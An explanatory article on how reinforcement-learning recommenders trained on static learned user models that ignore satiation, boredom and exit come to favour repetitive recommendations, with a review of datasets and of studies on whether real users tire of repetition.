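# Learned user models without boredom, satiation or exit, and the repetitive recommendations they reward

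## How a recommender is trained on a model of its users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, songs or products, to show each user of a service. Most recommenders learn from past behaviour to predict how much a user will like each item, then show the items with the highest predictions. This treats every recommendation as a separate event, but people use these services in sittings, and one recommendation can change how a user responds to later ones. *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an expensive product that a shopper does not buy today, but that leaves an impression of quality and so leads to a later purchase. To account for such effects, researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which sequence of choices brings the largest total reward.

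Training a recommender by trial and error on real users is expensive, so developers often fit a second model to records of past behaviour to predict how a user would respond to any item. The recommender is then trained on this user model's predictions, and errors in them affect what it learns. For example, the usual user model gives an item the same score however many similar items the user has just seen, and it never predicts that the user will leave.

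### Sessions, rewards and the return

A session, also called an "episode" or "trajectory", is one run of recommendations to one user, from the first item until the user exits or the session reaches a fixed maximum length. At each step, a rule called the policy picks the next item based on the state, a numerical summary of the situation so far. *EasyRL4Rec* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a code library for this kind of research, builds the state from the user's characteristics, the items already recommended and the user's responses to them. The policy's pick is called the action. The reward is the user's response expressed as a number, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or the fraction of a video that the user watched.

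Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of a session's rewards with later rewards marked down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first recommendation, r₂ for the second, and so on to the end of the session. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses γ = 0.9 for a video recommender, which gives the thirtieth reward about 5 percent of the weight of the first.

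Test scores normally add up the rewards without the discount. If every recommendation earns the same reward, stretching a session from 10 steps to 30 triples the plain sum but raises the discounted return (at γ = 0.9) by only 47 percent. Training on the discounted return therefore rewards a policy less for keeping a user around than the test score does.

### Why developers train on a model instead of on people

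The most basic reason to train on a model of users is that training takes so many recommendations. A single training run in the video experiment by Corcoll and colleagues takes 100 rounds of about 10,000 recommendations each, or about a million in all, and they ran it three times for each of four versions of the policy. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a paper on product search at the Chinese retailer Taobao, lists the drawbacks of training on live customers as expense, days to months of waiting, and bad experiences for the customers. In live training, real people receive the poor recommendations that a half-trained policy makes.

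To learn which of two videos suits a user better at a given moment, a learning algorithm would ideally try both from the same starting point. This is impossible with a person, because the first video changes their state before they see the second. A user model can predict responses to any number of candidate items from the same history, an advantage that *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) builds on. That paper uses a language model as its user model, and *SimRec* (2026) can also use one, so training recommenders on user models has continued beyond the older kinds of model.

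The policy can also learn directly from the records, without a user model, but the records cover few of the sessions that a new policy would produce. Yu and colleagues tried both approaches on the same video data. In the test, the best of four methods that learned only from records earned 8.57 per session, while a standard method trained on a user model earned 25.24.

### From log to policy

Developers start with a log of which items users were shown and how they responded. They fit the user model to this log by ordinary supervised learning, adjusting the model until its predictions match the recorded responses.

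The user model is usually DeepFM, which Guo, Tang and colleagues (2017) designed to predict the probability of a click. It turns each feature of the user and the item (such as an ID, an age group or a category) into a short list of numbers, and passes these to two components. A factorization machine adds up the effects of single features and pairs of features, while a neural network models more complicated combinations. DeepFM computes its prediction from the sum of the two outputs.

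This design could include a feature for what the user watched last, but recommendation researchers commonly leave it out. In an experiment on film ratings, Corcoll and colleagues had five DeepFM models score every possible pair of user and film in advance, then stored the average score for each pair in a table. The reward for recommending a film to a user is the average score for that pair, so it is the same at step 2 as at step 25. A user model whose score does not depend on what the user has just seen is a static user model.

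The next step is to train the policy. The training program draws a user, the policy picks an item, the user model returns a predicted reward, and the program updates the state before the policy picks again. After many sessions, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards choices that brought high returns. The state includes the recent items, so the policy could learn to avoid repetition, but a static user model gives no higher reward for doing so.

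Most of the policies in this field come from actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor is the policy and assigns each item a probability, while the critic estimates the expected return from the current state. The algorithm makes a recommendation more likely in similar states if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is the basic form, a variant of a method from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016). PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value in a single update, which keeps one lucky batch of sessions from changing the policy drastically.

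During training, the actor draws items at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. In the tests by Corcoll and colleagues, it always picks the most probable item.

### The test, and why it needs a different environment

The last stage runs the finished policy in an environment, a program that simulates the user, returns the rewards and determines when a session ends. This environment should be different from the user model used in training. A policy optimized heavily for predicted rewards will exploit the places where the model's predictions are too high, and testing it on the same model would count those errors as successes.

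Yu and colleagues observed this with film ratings. They trained several user models, adding a different number of presumed dislikes to the training data for each. The models with the fewest additions predicted users' ratings most accurately, but a policy trained on them earned high predicted rewards and disappointing true ones. The team suspects that the models exaggerated scores for films that rarely appear in the log. Shi and colleagues had earlier found the same problem at Taobao, where a strong learning algorithm did well with simulated shoppers and poorly with real ones, so they added a penalty for actions unlike those in the log. A live trial then showed that a policy trained this way on a user model could serve real people better. Customers bought something on 10.1 percent of its result pages, against 9.6 and 9.8 percent for two policies trained on the log by supervised methods.

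Academic researchers rarely have a live platform on which to test a policy, so they need recorded responses. The policy may pick any item in the catalogue, but an ordinary log has no response for most pairs of user and item. A missing response isn't evidence of dislike, since the old recommender may never have offered the item. The tester can fill the gaps with predictions, but then the test relies on another model's output instead of users' actual responses.

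Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, measured how much missing data distorts comparisons of recommenders. They started with a nearly complete user-video table, hid between 10 and 90 percent of it, and reran a comparison of eight recommenders, four of which can ask users questions between recommendations. When simulated users would accept any of several videos they liked, the ranking of the eight changed with the amount of data hidden, even when the entries were hidden at random. Filling the gaps with predictions corrected only some of the distortion.

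### The data: KuaiRec, KuaiRand and VirtualTaobao

Much of the work on repetition uses data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and comes largely from one circle of researchers. Chongming Gao of the University of Science and Technology of China is the first author of both Kuaishou datasets and of *CIRS*, and a co-author of EasyRL4Rec.

| Data | Users | Videos | Recorded responses | Share of pairs filled |
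|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, training log | 7,176 | 10,728 | 12,530,806 | 16.3% |
| KuaiRec, test matrix | 1,411 | 3,327 | 4,676,570 | 99.6% |
| KuaiRand, training log | 27,285 | 7,551 | 1,436,609 | about 0.7% |
| KuaiRand, random exposures for testing | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | about 0.6% |

KuaiRec's test matrix covers 99.6 percent of the possible pairs of its users and videos. The rest are blank because some users had blocked certain authors. To build the matrix, Gao and colleagues picked users and videos with many views already recorded between them in the summer of 2020, then spent 15 days adding the missing videos to those users' feeds. They acknowledge that this selection favours popular videos. Each video has one to four of 31 category tags, such as sports or gaming. The training log excludes every user-video pair in the test matrix.

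The reward is the watch ratio, the time a user spent on a video divided by the video's length. The ratio goes above 1 when someone replays the video. Gao and colleagues built the KuaiEnv environment on this matrix for *CIRS*. KuaiEnv treats each recorded ratio as the user's fixed interest in that video and uses a hand-written quit rule to end sessions that repeat a category.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses the missing responses in another way. Over about two weeks in 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random, without telling users. Because these videos were chosen at random, the responses to them aren't biased by the old recommender's selections. When a new recommender is trained on this data, the reward is usually whether the user clicked.

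But an average user saw only about 43 of the 7,583 videos this way. Researchers fill in the rest by matrix factorization so that a policy can pick any video. This method gives every user and every video a short list of numbers and predicts the response from how well the two lists match. More than 99 percent of the user-video pairs in a KuaiRand test are therefore static predictions, so a KuaiRand score depends mostly on a second model's guesses rather than on what people did, as a KuaiRec score does.

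VirtualTaobao is even further from recorded behaviour. Shi and colleagues trained it on about 400 million records from Taobao, using a method that adjusts simulated shoppers until a second network can no longer distinguish their behaviour from that of real shoppers. In the version that recommendation researchers use, a shopper is a list of 88 numbers, a recommendation is a list of 27, and the reward is a whole number from 0 to 10. This version has no actual products or categories, so "similar items" can only mean lists of numbers that are close together. Another limitation, according to *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that the policy's recommendations have no effect on what the shopper does next.

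### What the tests measure

Session length is the number of recommendations made before the session ends, and reward per step is the average reward per recommendation. Multiplying the two gives cumulative reward, the plain sum of the rewards in the session. Papers usually average these three measures over 100 test sessions, often capped at 30 steps each.

Cumulative reward is the main measure of performance, but it can hide very different behaviour. In the KuaiRec comparison by Yu and colleagues, a policy trained with DDPG earned more reward per step than one trained with A2C (1.02 against 0.84). But the A2C sessions lasted nearly 30 steps and the DDPG sessions only 9, so A2C earned a much higher total, 25.2 against 9.2. Whether the A2C policy was the better recommender depends on whether real users would have stayed as long as the simulated ones.

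Two other measures concern what the policy recommends. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that it recommends to at least one user; a policy with very low coverage sends everybody the same few items. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced majority category domination, the share of recommendations that come from dominant categories, meaning the most popular ones that together cover 80 percent of the items in the training data. These are 12 of the 31 categories in KuaiRec and 13 of the 46 in KuaiRand. Majority category domination measures popularity more than repetition, since a policy that showed one user only videos from one obscure category would score zero.

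## What the learned user model leaves out, and why repetition then scores best

A person who likes dance videos may enjoy the tenth in a row much less than the first. This is satiation, a fall in enjoyment of one kind of item after recent exposure to it. The person may also become bored and find the whole feed less attractive, so that even a cooking video has less appeal. Or the person may exit by closing the app. A static user model leaves out all three, so it can predict the highest return for a session of nothing but dance videos.

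### Where satiation, boredom and exit belong

Reinforcement learning describes a user with two functions. The reward function gives the reward for showing a particular item in a particular state. The transition function gives the state that comes next, including whether the session has ended. With a static user model, the reward function is

R(state, i) = r(u, i)

where r(u, i) is the model's score for user u and item i. The transition function adds the item and its reward to the session's history, then moves to the next step until the session reaches its maximum length. The state therefore includes the recent history, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Corcoll and colleagues are explicit about this in their film experiment, where DeepFM "does not read the user's sequential viewing history". They also use DeepFM to simulate users of Kuaishou.

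Satiation belongs in the reward function. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each kind of item its own satiation level s, which starts at zero:

reward = b − λs

next s = ρ(s + 1) after showing the item, or ρs after showing something else

Here b is the reward for a fresh item, λ sets how much satiation lowers the reward, and ρ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. With b = 3, λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, and ignoring noise, showing the same item four times in a row gives rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the recommender then shows something else once, the next showing of the original item gives about 1.6, so enjoyment returns gradually.

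Modeling boredom requires a variable for the user as a whole rather than for one kind of item. The transition function lowers this variable when recommendations repeat, and the reward function multiplies every item's score by it. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a simpler method in KuaiSim, a simulator built on KuaiRand. The simulated user starts with a limited number of interactions and loses one whenever consecutive lists of recommendations repeat a category. Repetition therefore shortens the session without making its videos less appealing, so this method models a mixture of boredom and exit.

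A user model should represent exit in its transition function, as a probability of moving to an end state with no further reward. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) notes that in the standard mathematical models, a recommender's choices affect its rewards but not the length of the interaction. The paper adds users who may leave for good when dissatisfied. Simulators that let users leave can still have a similar gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) modifies KuaiSim's leave module so that session length depends on how users respond to the recommendations.

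When a user exits, the recommender loses all the reward that the rest of the session would have brought. The user's response to the last video may show none of this loss, because they may have watched that video to the end. A model can therefore predict each response perfectly and still contain no information about exit.

### Why logs do not readily supply the missing effects

The usual loss for fitting a user model is a sum with one term for each view, measuring how far the model's prediction is from the recorded response. If the model's inputs describe only the user and the item, shuffling the log leaves this sum unchanged. In *CIRS*, Gao and colleagues criticize the underlying assumption that a user's satisfaction with an item equals a fixed interest in it.

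A model fitted this way averages over the circumstances in the log. Suppose a user watches 90 percent of a dance video that follows a different kind of video, but only 45 percent of one that follows another dance video. If nine in ten of the logged dance videos followed a different kind, the best single score for a dance video is 0.855. This is the correct average for the log, but it is nearly twice the true value for every video after the first in an all-dance session.

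Developers can give the model a user's history, but that history is evidence of taste as well as satiation. The language model in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* changes its predictions when the researchers modify a user's past, and it uses that past to infer preferences, such as a reader's liking for original fantasy worlds. Three dance videos watched to the end are a good reason to predict that the user likes dance, which raises the score for a fourth, whereas satiation would lower it. A model trained with the history could learn either effect or a mixture, depending on which is stronger in the log. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that current simulated users based on language models respond realistically in the short term but fail to capture fatigue.

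Logs contain few examples of heavy repetition, partly because platforms prevent it. TikTok (2021) promised not to recommend two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. Its general description of the feed also says that it replaces some top-ranked videos if they are too similar to each other. Yang and Xia (2023), in *Graph Exploration Matters*, started from a WeChat feed that already limited the number of items with the same category or tags. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) describes a rule at LinkedIn that multiplies a post's score by a constant factor for each earlier post from the same creator. With a factor of 0.6, the third post keeps 36 percent of its score.

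Such rules are still in use. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce team, replaces much of the hand-written logic for assembling recommendations with a learned policy but keeps some hard constraints, including a limit on tagged items within a sliding window. None of these platforms reports how much its rules changed the logs that researchers train on, but a rule that acts before the user sees anything removes the sequences that would show how people respond to repetition.

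Kuaishou's data suggest that the extreme cases are rare. Of the 34.2 million views in the field study for *CIRS*, only 31,277, or about 0.1 percent, were in the group at 50 videos with the same tag within an hour, and those videos were not necessarily consecutive.

The random recommendations in KuaiRand don't fill this gap. Each intervention replaced a single video in a recommended list, so the rest of the list still came from the ordinary recommender. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also point out in *When Category Means Move* (2026) that the data omit the random video's position in the list and the video it replaced. The commonly used version, KuaiRand-Pure, keeps only views of videos from the pool used for random recommendations. Much of what a user saw just before a given video is therefore missing, so a model can't learn the effect of those views.

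The same audit found that responses depend heavily on how a video reaches the user. It compared ordinary and random recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, capped at 1, was 0.336 in ordinary recommendations and 0.133 in random ones. Most of the gap came from different responses to the same videos, and the rest came from the two kinds of recommendation showing these videos in different proportions. The ordinary recommender chooses which of these users see a video and when, so a logged average partly reflects those choices, and a static score fitted to it may not hold under a new policy.

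People who watch many similar videos also differ from those who don't. Suppose half the users are dance fans who watch 95 percent of every dance video, however many come in a row. The other half watch 85 percent of the first, enjoy the second less, and then leave. The average share watched is 90 percent for the first video and 95 percent from the third on, when only the fans remain. In the log, repetition appears to increase enjoyment, although no user enjoyed the videos more because of it. Overall activity can mislead in a similar way, because heavy users of an app see more repetition and are also more likely to return.

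Exits are harder still to interpret, because a log shows only that the views stopped. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants described leaving or switching platforms when recommendations no longer matched their interests or became too repetitive. These two reasons call for different corrections but would look the same in a log. People also stop because they are satisfied. *Tasks, Time, and Tools* (2024) surveyed people about why they stop searching for information online, which is a different activity from watching a feed. About as many stopped because they felt finished (9 percent) as because they ran out of energy (10 percent).

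Exit may be hard to learn even without this ambiguity. In their 2023 paper on the Matthew effect, the tendency of popular items to become more dominant, Gao and colleagues cut real logs into sessions with a hand-written quit rule, so every exit had the same known cause, a repeated category. They trained four methods directly on these sessions, without a user model, and all four did poorly. The researchers' explanation is that it is "extremely difficult to capture the exit mechanism from the sparse logs". The methods could also have failed for other reasons, since several deliberately stay close to the logged behaviour. Even so, real exits are harder to learn than the ones in this experiment.

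### Why repetition has the highest predicted return

For a session of T steps, a static user model predicts the return

G = r(u, i₁) + γr(u, i₂) + γ²r(u, i₃) + … + γᵀ⁻¹r(u, i_T)

where i₁ is the first item, i₂ the second, and so on. Changing one item affects only its own term, and no choice of items changes T. The return is therefore highest when every term is as high as possible, so the best policy shows the top-scoring item at every step. This is true for any discount factor γ above zero.

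It also means that planning ahead, the reason for using reinforcement learning, brings no benefit, because sorting the items by score would find the same policy. Leqi and colleagues show that in their model, too, always choosing the highest immediate reward is optimal if there is no satiation.

With satiation, choosing the highest immediate reward each time can fail to maximize the total. Take two songs with base rewards of 1.75 and 1.00, three steps, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. This strategy plays the better song twice, which leaves the two songs tied at 1.00, so the total is 4.00 whichever is played third. Playing the weaker song second gives the better one time to recover and raises the total to 4.25. If all the songs have the same base reward and the same satiation, the best plan is to cycle through them.

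Many systems forbid showing the same item twice in a session. Yu and colleagues include this rule as an option in their library, and Kuaishou applies such a rule to its real feed. The best policy under a static model then shows the user's 30 highest-scoring items once each. The rule prevents repeated videos but still allows repeated categories. KuaiRec's test matrix has at least 107 videos per category on average, so one category can fill a whole session.

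To see how much this can matter, suppose a user's scores are 0.90 for dance, 0.80 for comedy, 0.75 for sport, 0.70 for cooking and 0.65 for travel. Every video in a category has the same score, each category has plenty of videos, and a session lasts at most 30 steps. The table gives the cumulative reward of three plans, first as the static model predicts it and then for four kinds of user who differ only in how they respond to repetition.

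| User | Dance only | Dance and comedy in turn | All five in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model's prediction | 27.0 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Satiation, full recovery after one other video | 1.8 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Satiation, gradual recovery | 1.8 | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Boredom | 8.6 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Exit after three in a row | 2.7 | 25.5 | 22.8 |

In both satiation rows, enjoyment halves with each consecutive video from a category, so an all-dance session totals 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or about 1.8. The row with gradual recovery uses the formula from Leqi and colleagues, with ρ = 0.5 and λ equal to each category's score. In the boredom row, each repeat lowers the value of that video and every later one by 10 percent. The user in the last row watches three dance videos at full enjoyment and then leaves, for a total of 2.7.

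The static model ranks the all-dance session first, but that session is the worst of the three plans for every user in the table. The model's prediction for rotating through all five categories is almost exactly right because that plan rarely triggers the effects the model leaves out. Checking its predictions against results from varied sessions would therefore make the model look reliable.

The best plan depends on how repetition affects users, so knowing that they dislike it isn't enough. Alternating between dance and comedy beats the full rotation if enjoyment of a category recovers completely after one video from another, but does worse if recovery is gradual. Boredom, unlike satiation, also lowers enjoyment of other categories. After ten dance videos in a row, a comedy video is still worth its full 0.80 to a user with satiation, but only 0.31 to a bored user. Switching category at that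 point restores the session for the user with satiation but is too late for the bored user.

### A different error: scores that are too high for rare items

Policies trained on user models also fail because some of the models' scores are wrong. Yu and colleagues suspect this happened with rarely logged films. They suggest adding more presumed dislikes to the training data, even though this makes the model's predictions less accurate overall.

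That error affects particular pairs of user and film, so even the first recommendation of a session can disappoint. If the model omits satiation, its prediction is right for the first dance video and too high from the second on. If it omits exit, every video can earn its predicted reward until the user leaves. Average reward per step would then look normal, and the problem would show only in the session length.

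More responses to rare films would correct their scores, but more responses of the same kind would not add satiation or exit to a static model. If a model reproduced every entry in KuaiRec's test matrix exactly, its best session would still be the user's 30 highest-scoring videos, even if all of them were about dance. KuaiEnv takes its rewards from this matrix, so it needs a hand-written quit rule.

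Fixing one error can even make the other worse. A common protection against exaggerated scores is to subtract a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The penalty steers the policy away from items that the log covers poorly and towards the popular categories that it covers well. In tests on KuaiRec, Gao and colleagues found that a larger λ (here the weight of the penalty, not the strength of satiation) raised the reward per step but also the share of recommendations from dominant categories. Those recommendations can still vary a lot, but the policy has fewer categories to choose from.

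### When repetition does not follow

The derivation describes the best policy under a static model, which a trained policy may not reach. Actor-critic methods draw items at random during training, so early sessions are varied whatever the scores. This variety shrinks as the algorithm learns to favour the highest-scoring items. It disappears in tests that always pick the most probable item, unless a ban on repeated items forces a change.

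Some methods keep the policy varied with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many items. Under a static user model, the best policy then chooses each item with probability proportional to exp(score / w), where w is the weight of the bonus. If each category in the example is treated as a single choice, a policy with w = 0.1 picks dance about 55 percent of the time, comedy 20 percent, sport 12 percent, and cooking and travel the rest. With w = 0.01, it picks dance more than 99.9 percent of the time. Corcoll and colleagues set the weight to zero for their A2C policies on KuaiRand. They attribute the ordinary policy's short sessions there to the fact that it pursues only immediate reward.

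An entropy bonus spreads the choices without accounting for what the user has just seen. Even with w = 0.1, 30 independent draws contain three dance videos in a row about 96 percent of the time, so a user who leaves after three in a row would rarely finish the session.

Close scores can also produce variety by accident. The example gives every video in a category the same score, but real scores vary within categories. Suppose each category's best video has the score given above and each further video scores 0.005 less than the one before. With a ban on repeated items, 25 of the 30 highest-scoring videos are still about dance, but that number falls to 13 if each video scores 0.02 less than the one before.

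Even then, spreading those 13 dance videos across the session does not raise the total score the model predicts. Without discounting, the total is the same in any order. With discounting, the best order runs from the highest score to the lowest, which puts five dance videos at the start. The user in the last row of the table would tolerate only three.

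## Do real users tire of repetition and leave?

The users in the table above are invented, but the quit rules in KuaiEnv and similar environments are based on two studies of real logs by teams led by Chongming Gao. In both studies, people who saw more repetition were less satisfied or less likely to come back. However, neither team assigned repetition at random, and in experiments that did assign it randomly, people often wanted more of the same, at least for a while.

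### Similar videos within an hour

For *CIRS*, Gao and colleagues examined 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos by 7,176 Kuaishou users from 5 to 11 August 2020. They treated the watch ratio and the time a user spent in a video's comments section as signs of satisfaction.

They grouped the views first by how many videos with the same tag the user had watched within an hour, and then by how long ago the user had last watched one. Average watch ratio and comment time both fell as the count rose and as the gap shortened. The paper calls its hypothesis that overexposure lowers satisfaction "empirically proved", and uses it to derive a rule that makes simulated users quit when bored.

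The paper cites the size of its groups, the smallest of which has about 31,000 views, as evidence of statistical significance. A large group makes an average more precise, but a significance test has to compare the groups and account for many views coming from the same person. These users averaged about 680 views a day each, so 31,000 views may represent relatively few people. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a steady slope in this much data, but it is harder to determine what the slope means.

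People who see many similar videos in an hour tend to spend less time on each one. Suppose every video lasts a minute and one in five is about dance. A user who watches everything to the end sees 12 dance videos in an hour, five minutes apart, with a watch ratio of 1. Another swipes on after 12 seconds, and so sees 60 dance videos, one a minute, with a watch ratio of 0.2. Neither user is tiring of anything, yet a chart of the two would show the watch ratio falling as the count rises and the gap shortens, just as in the Kuaishou data. Time in the comments has the same problem, since users who spend longer there have less of the hour left for videos.

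Comparing users who watched the same total number of videos in the hour would have removed much of this effect, but the study doesn't control for activity. The results after long gaps are also ambiguous, because someone who hasn't seen a dance video for seven hours has probably just reopened the app. A high watch ratio could mean they have recovered from dance videos or from the app as a whole.

Dance fans like those in the previous section's example should bias the watch ratio upward where the count is high, but the ratio fell anyway. Some satiation is therefore plausible, but the study can't show how much of the slope satiation explains.

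### Returning the next day

In their 2023 paper on the Matthew effect, Gao and colleagues used two much larger logs to study a slower response, whether a user comes back the next day. KuaiRand-27K, the full version of KuaiRand, has 322 million views by 27,285 users over a month in 2022, with 62 categories. LFM-1b has 1.09 billion plays by 120,322 users of the music service Last.fm, from January 2013 to August 2014.

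For each user and day, they calculated

repeat rate = number of views ÷ number of different categories viewed

A user with 20 views in three categories has a repeat rate of 6.67. The researchers also calculated the rate for individual videos and, for music, for tracks and artists. They grouped users by daily views to allow for differences in overall activity. In nearly all of these groups, the share of users who returned fell as the repeat rate rose.

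This is a better design than the first study's. Any difference in activity that remains within a group should make repetition look good, because the more active users would have both higher repeat rates and higher return rates, but the decline still appeared.

But the repeat rate doesn't measure the kind of repetition that matters to a quit rule. Among users with 100 views each, it depends only on the number of categories, so 20 categories give a rate of 5 and 10 categories give a rate of 10. The finding is then that people who watched more kinds of video were more likely to return. Perhaps variety kept them interested, or perhaps people with many interests have more reasons to open the app. The rate also doesn't depend on the order of the videos, so fifty dance videos followed by fifty cooking videos have the same rate as the same videos alternated.

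Whether a user returns the next day is also different from whether they leave a session early. A bored user can close the app after five minutes and return the next morning, while a satisfied user can watch for two hours and have no time the next day. Splitting users by daily views hides the effect that would justify a quit rule. If repetition makes people stop early, they have fewer views, and the study then compares them with other people who watched little.

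*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), a study done at Spotify, found a similar association. Users who listened to more diverse music were more likely to stay with the service and to become paying subscribers. Those whose listening became more diverse over time relied less on recommendations and chose more music themselves. It is therefore hard to attribute these outcomes to variety alone, since people who look for music themselves may already be more committed to the service.

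### Experiments in which people wanted more of the same

In *Down a Rabbit Hole*, the marketing researchers Woolley and Sharif (2022) showed people several similar videos or images in a row, then offered them a choice between more of the same and something else. People were more likely to choose another similar item after a run of similar ones, even though the experimenters had picked the first items.

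In one experiment that Woolley and Sharif describe in the NZ Herald, participants watched either one music video or five, then chose between another music video and a work task. Those who had watched five were 10 percent more likely to choose another video. In a second experiment, everyone watched the same two videos, but only half saw them labelled "educational videos". The label made people 21 percent more likely to choose another video of that kind. They explain both results by saying that a run of similar items brings the category to mind, so people feel immersed in it and expect to enjoy the next item more.

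The result surprised Woolley, who had expected people to be satiated. According to *Pictures, videos can send viewers down a 'rabbit hole'* (Fleischman, 2021), the pair ran 13 studies partly to check that the effect was stable. After a gap of two days, however, people tended to choose something different. Interviewed for *The Psychology Behind Online Rabbit Holes* (Bawa and Pelaez-Martinez, 2023), the researchers added that standalone short stories did not produce the effect. They also acknowledged that they had measured switching to another kind of activity, whereas in real life people often stop because they need to sleep or work.

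These experiments don't rule out satiation. How people respond after two to five videos is weak evidence of how they would respond to the thirtieth, and expecting to enjoy the next video isn't the same as enjoying it. The experiments are, however, evidence against a rule that makes every user leave after a handful of similar videos.

The experiment closest to a recommender session is in Kim and Lee (2026), *WatchLens*. Thirty students used a short-video site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. Beside each video, the site listed others to watch next. For two days this list contained only videos from the current video's category, and for the other two it drew evenly on all five of the site's categories. Half the students had the mixed list first. The table gives medians across students for the first three measures and averages for the last two.

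| Measure | Same-category list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on one video's page | 44.8 seconds | 34.0 seconds |
| Watch time per session | 1,078.5 seconds | 700.2 seconds |
| Videos per session | 25 | 23 |
| Left a video to return to the home feed | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Left a video to exit the site | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The same-category list kept students watching about 50 percent longer per session, mostly because they spent more time on each video. The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. The exit rates were about the same, so here repetition did not drive people away.

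Thirty students are a small sample, and the daily minimum limited their freedom to leave. The home feed also always mixed the five categories, so a student who had seen enough dance could go back to it without closing the site. A simulated user in KuaiEnv doesn't have that option, because it receives one video at a time and can't ask for a change. The experiment therefore shows that people like to have more of the same on offer, but not that they would accept a feed with nothing else.

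A large field experiment at Spotify gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) compared podcast recommendations based on each user's music history with recommendations of podcasts popular in the user's demographic group. Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent and reduced the diversity of each person's podcast listening by 11.5 percent. The personalized podcasts were presumably also more relevant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of relevance. Holtz warns that the loss of diversity could still affect whether users stay.

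### Boredom and fatigue in short-video use

TikTok users seem to concentrate on a few topics for a day and then move on. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos and sorted the videos by content into 100 clusters. On a typical day, a user's top five clusters took up about half of the watch time, although the app recommended videos from about 52 clusters. By the next day, about four of those five had changed. Over six months, the top five accounted for only about a fifth of the watch time. Users may be tiring of topics, or TikTok's algorithm may be changing what it offers, and the histories don't show which.

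The same team asked 68 people to rate ten-minute sessions of their own feeds. Sessions that differed more from a person's history received slightly higher ratings for content (p = 0.02). This is evidence that people like novelty, but a session can be very different from someone's history without being varied, such as ten minutes of only beekeeping videos for someone who had never watched any.

The pattern of likes in the donated histories was closer to what Woolley and Sharif found. The ten videos before a liked video were more similar to it than the ten after. Masood and colleagues suggest that a run of similar videos may encourage people to like one, or that TikTok tries something different after a like. If the first explanation is right, interest can still be growing after ten or so similar videos.

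Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, studied fatigue with watching in general. They borrowed a formula from the economics of addiction:

enjoyment = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here C grows with the time spent on the current video, T with the time already spent watching in the session, and a, b and w are numbers fitted to the data. The researchers report that enjoyment rises at first and then falls, with a peak at 6.7 minutes in a log from 10,000 volunteers and 4.9 minutes in KuaiRec. However, the formula produces a peak whenever a and b are positive, so the data determined where the peak fell more than whether there was one. The formula also doesn't include category.

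To study variety, the team trained a language model to imitate users with these patterns, then reordered its recommendations to balance the categories. The simulated peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3. The researchers interpret this as variety breaking a habit that similar videos prolong, the opposite of what a quit rule assumes. Yet in their closing discussion they name similar content as a main cause of fatigue. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, because the reordering also promoted less popular videos and no real user watched the result.

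Other work links fatigue to stopping without involving repetition. In *From information quality to episodic discontinuation intention* (2026), people who felt more emotional fatigue while browsing reported a stronger wish to stop. The paper warns against treating that wish as evidence that they left. *Perceived AIGC saturation and AI content fatigue on short-video platforms* (2026) separates fatigue with AI-generated videos from fatigue with the platform, much as a user model needs to separate satiation from boredom.

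Skipping may also cause boredom. Tubefilter (2024), in *Research shows that the cure for boredom is to watch rather than swipe*, reports on experiments at the University of Toronto Scarborough in which switching between videos, or jumping around within one, made people more bored and less satisfied. This is a second reason for caution about the Kuaishou study, since a low watch ratio there might be a cause of boredom as well as a sign of it.

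### Too much novelty

More variety in a feed also has a drawback, because it takes a recommender away from what the user likes best. The comparison by Zhang, Lu and colleagues in the previous section is an extreme case, in which Kuaishou users watched far less of randomly chosen videos than of ordinary recommendations.

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for the point at which more novelty stops helping. They ran four standard recommenders on records of film ratings and music listening, and measured how evenly each list covered different kinds of content. As a stand-in for usefulness, they checked whether the list contained the item the user chose next. As lists became more varied on the music data, usefulness fell steadily for one recommender and rose then levelled off for another. It changed less on the film data.

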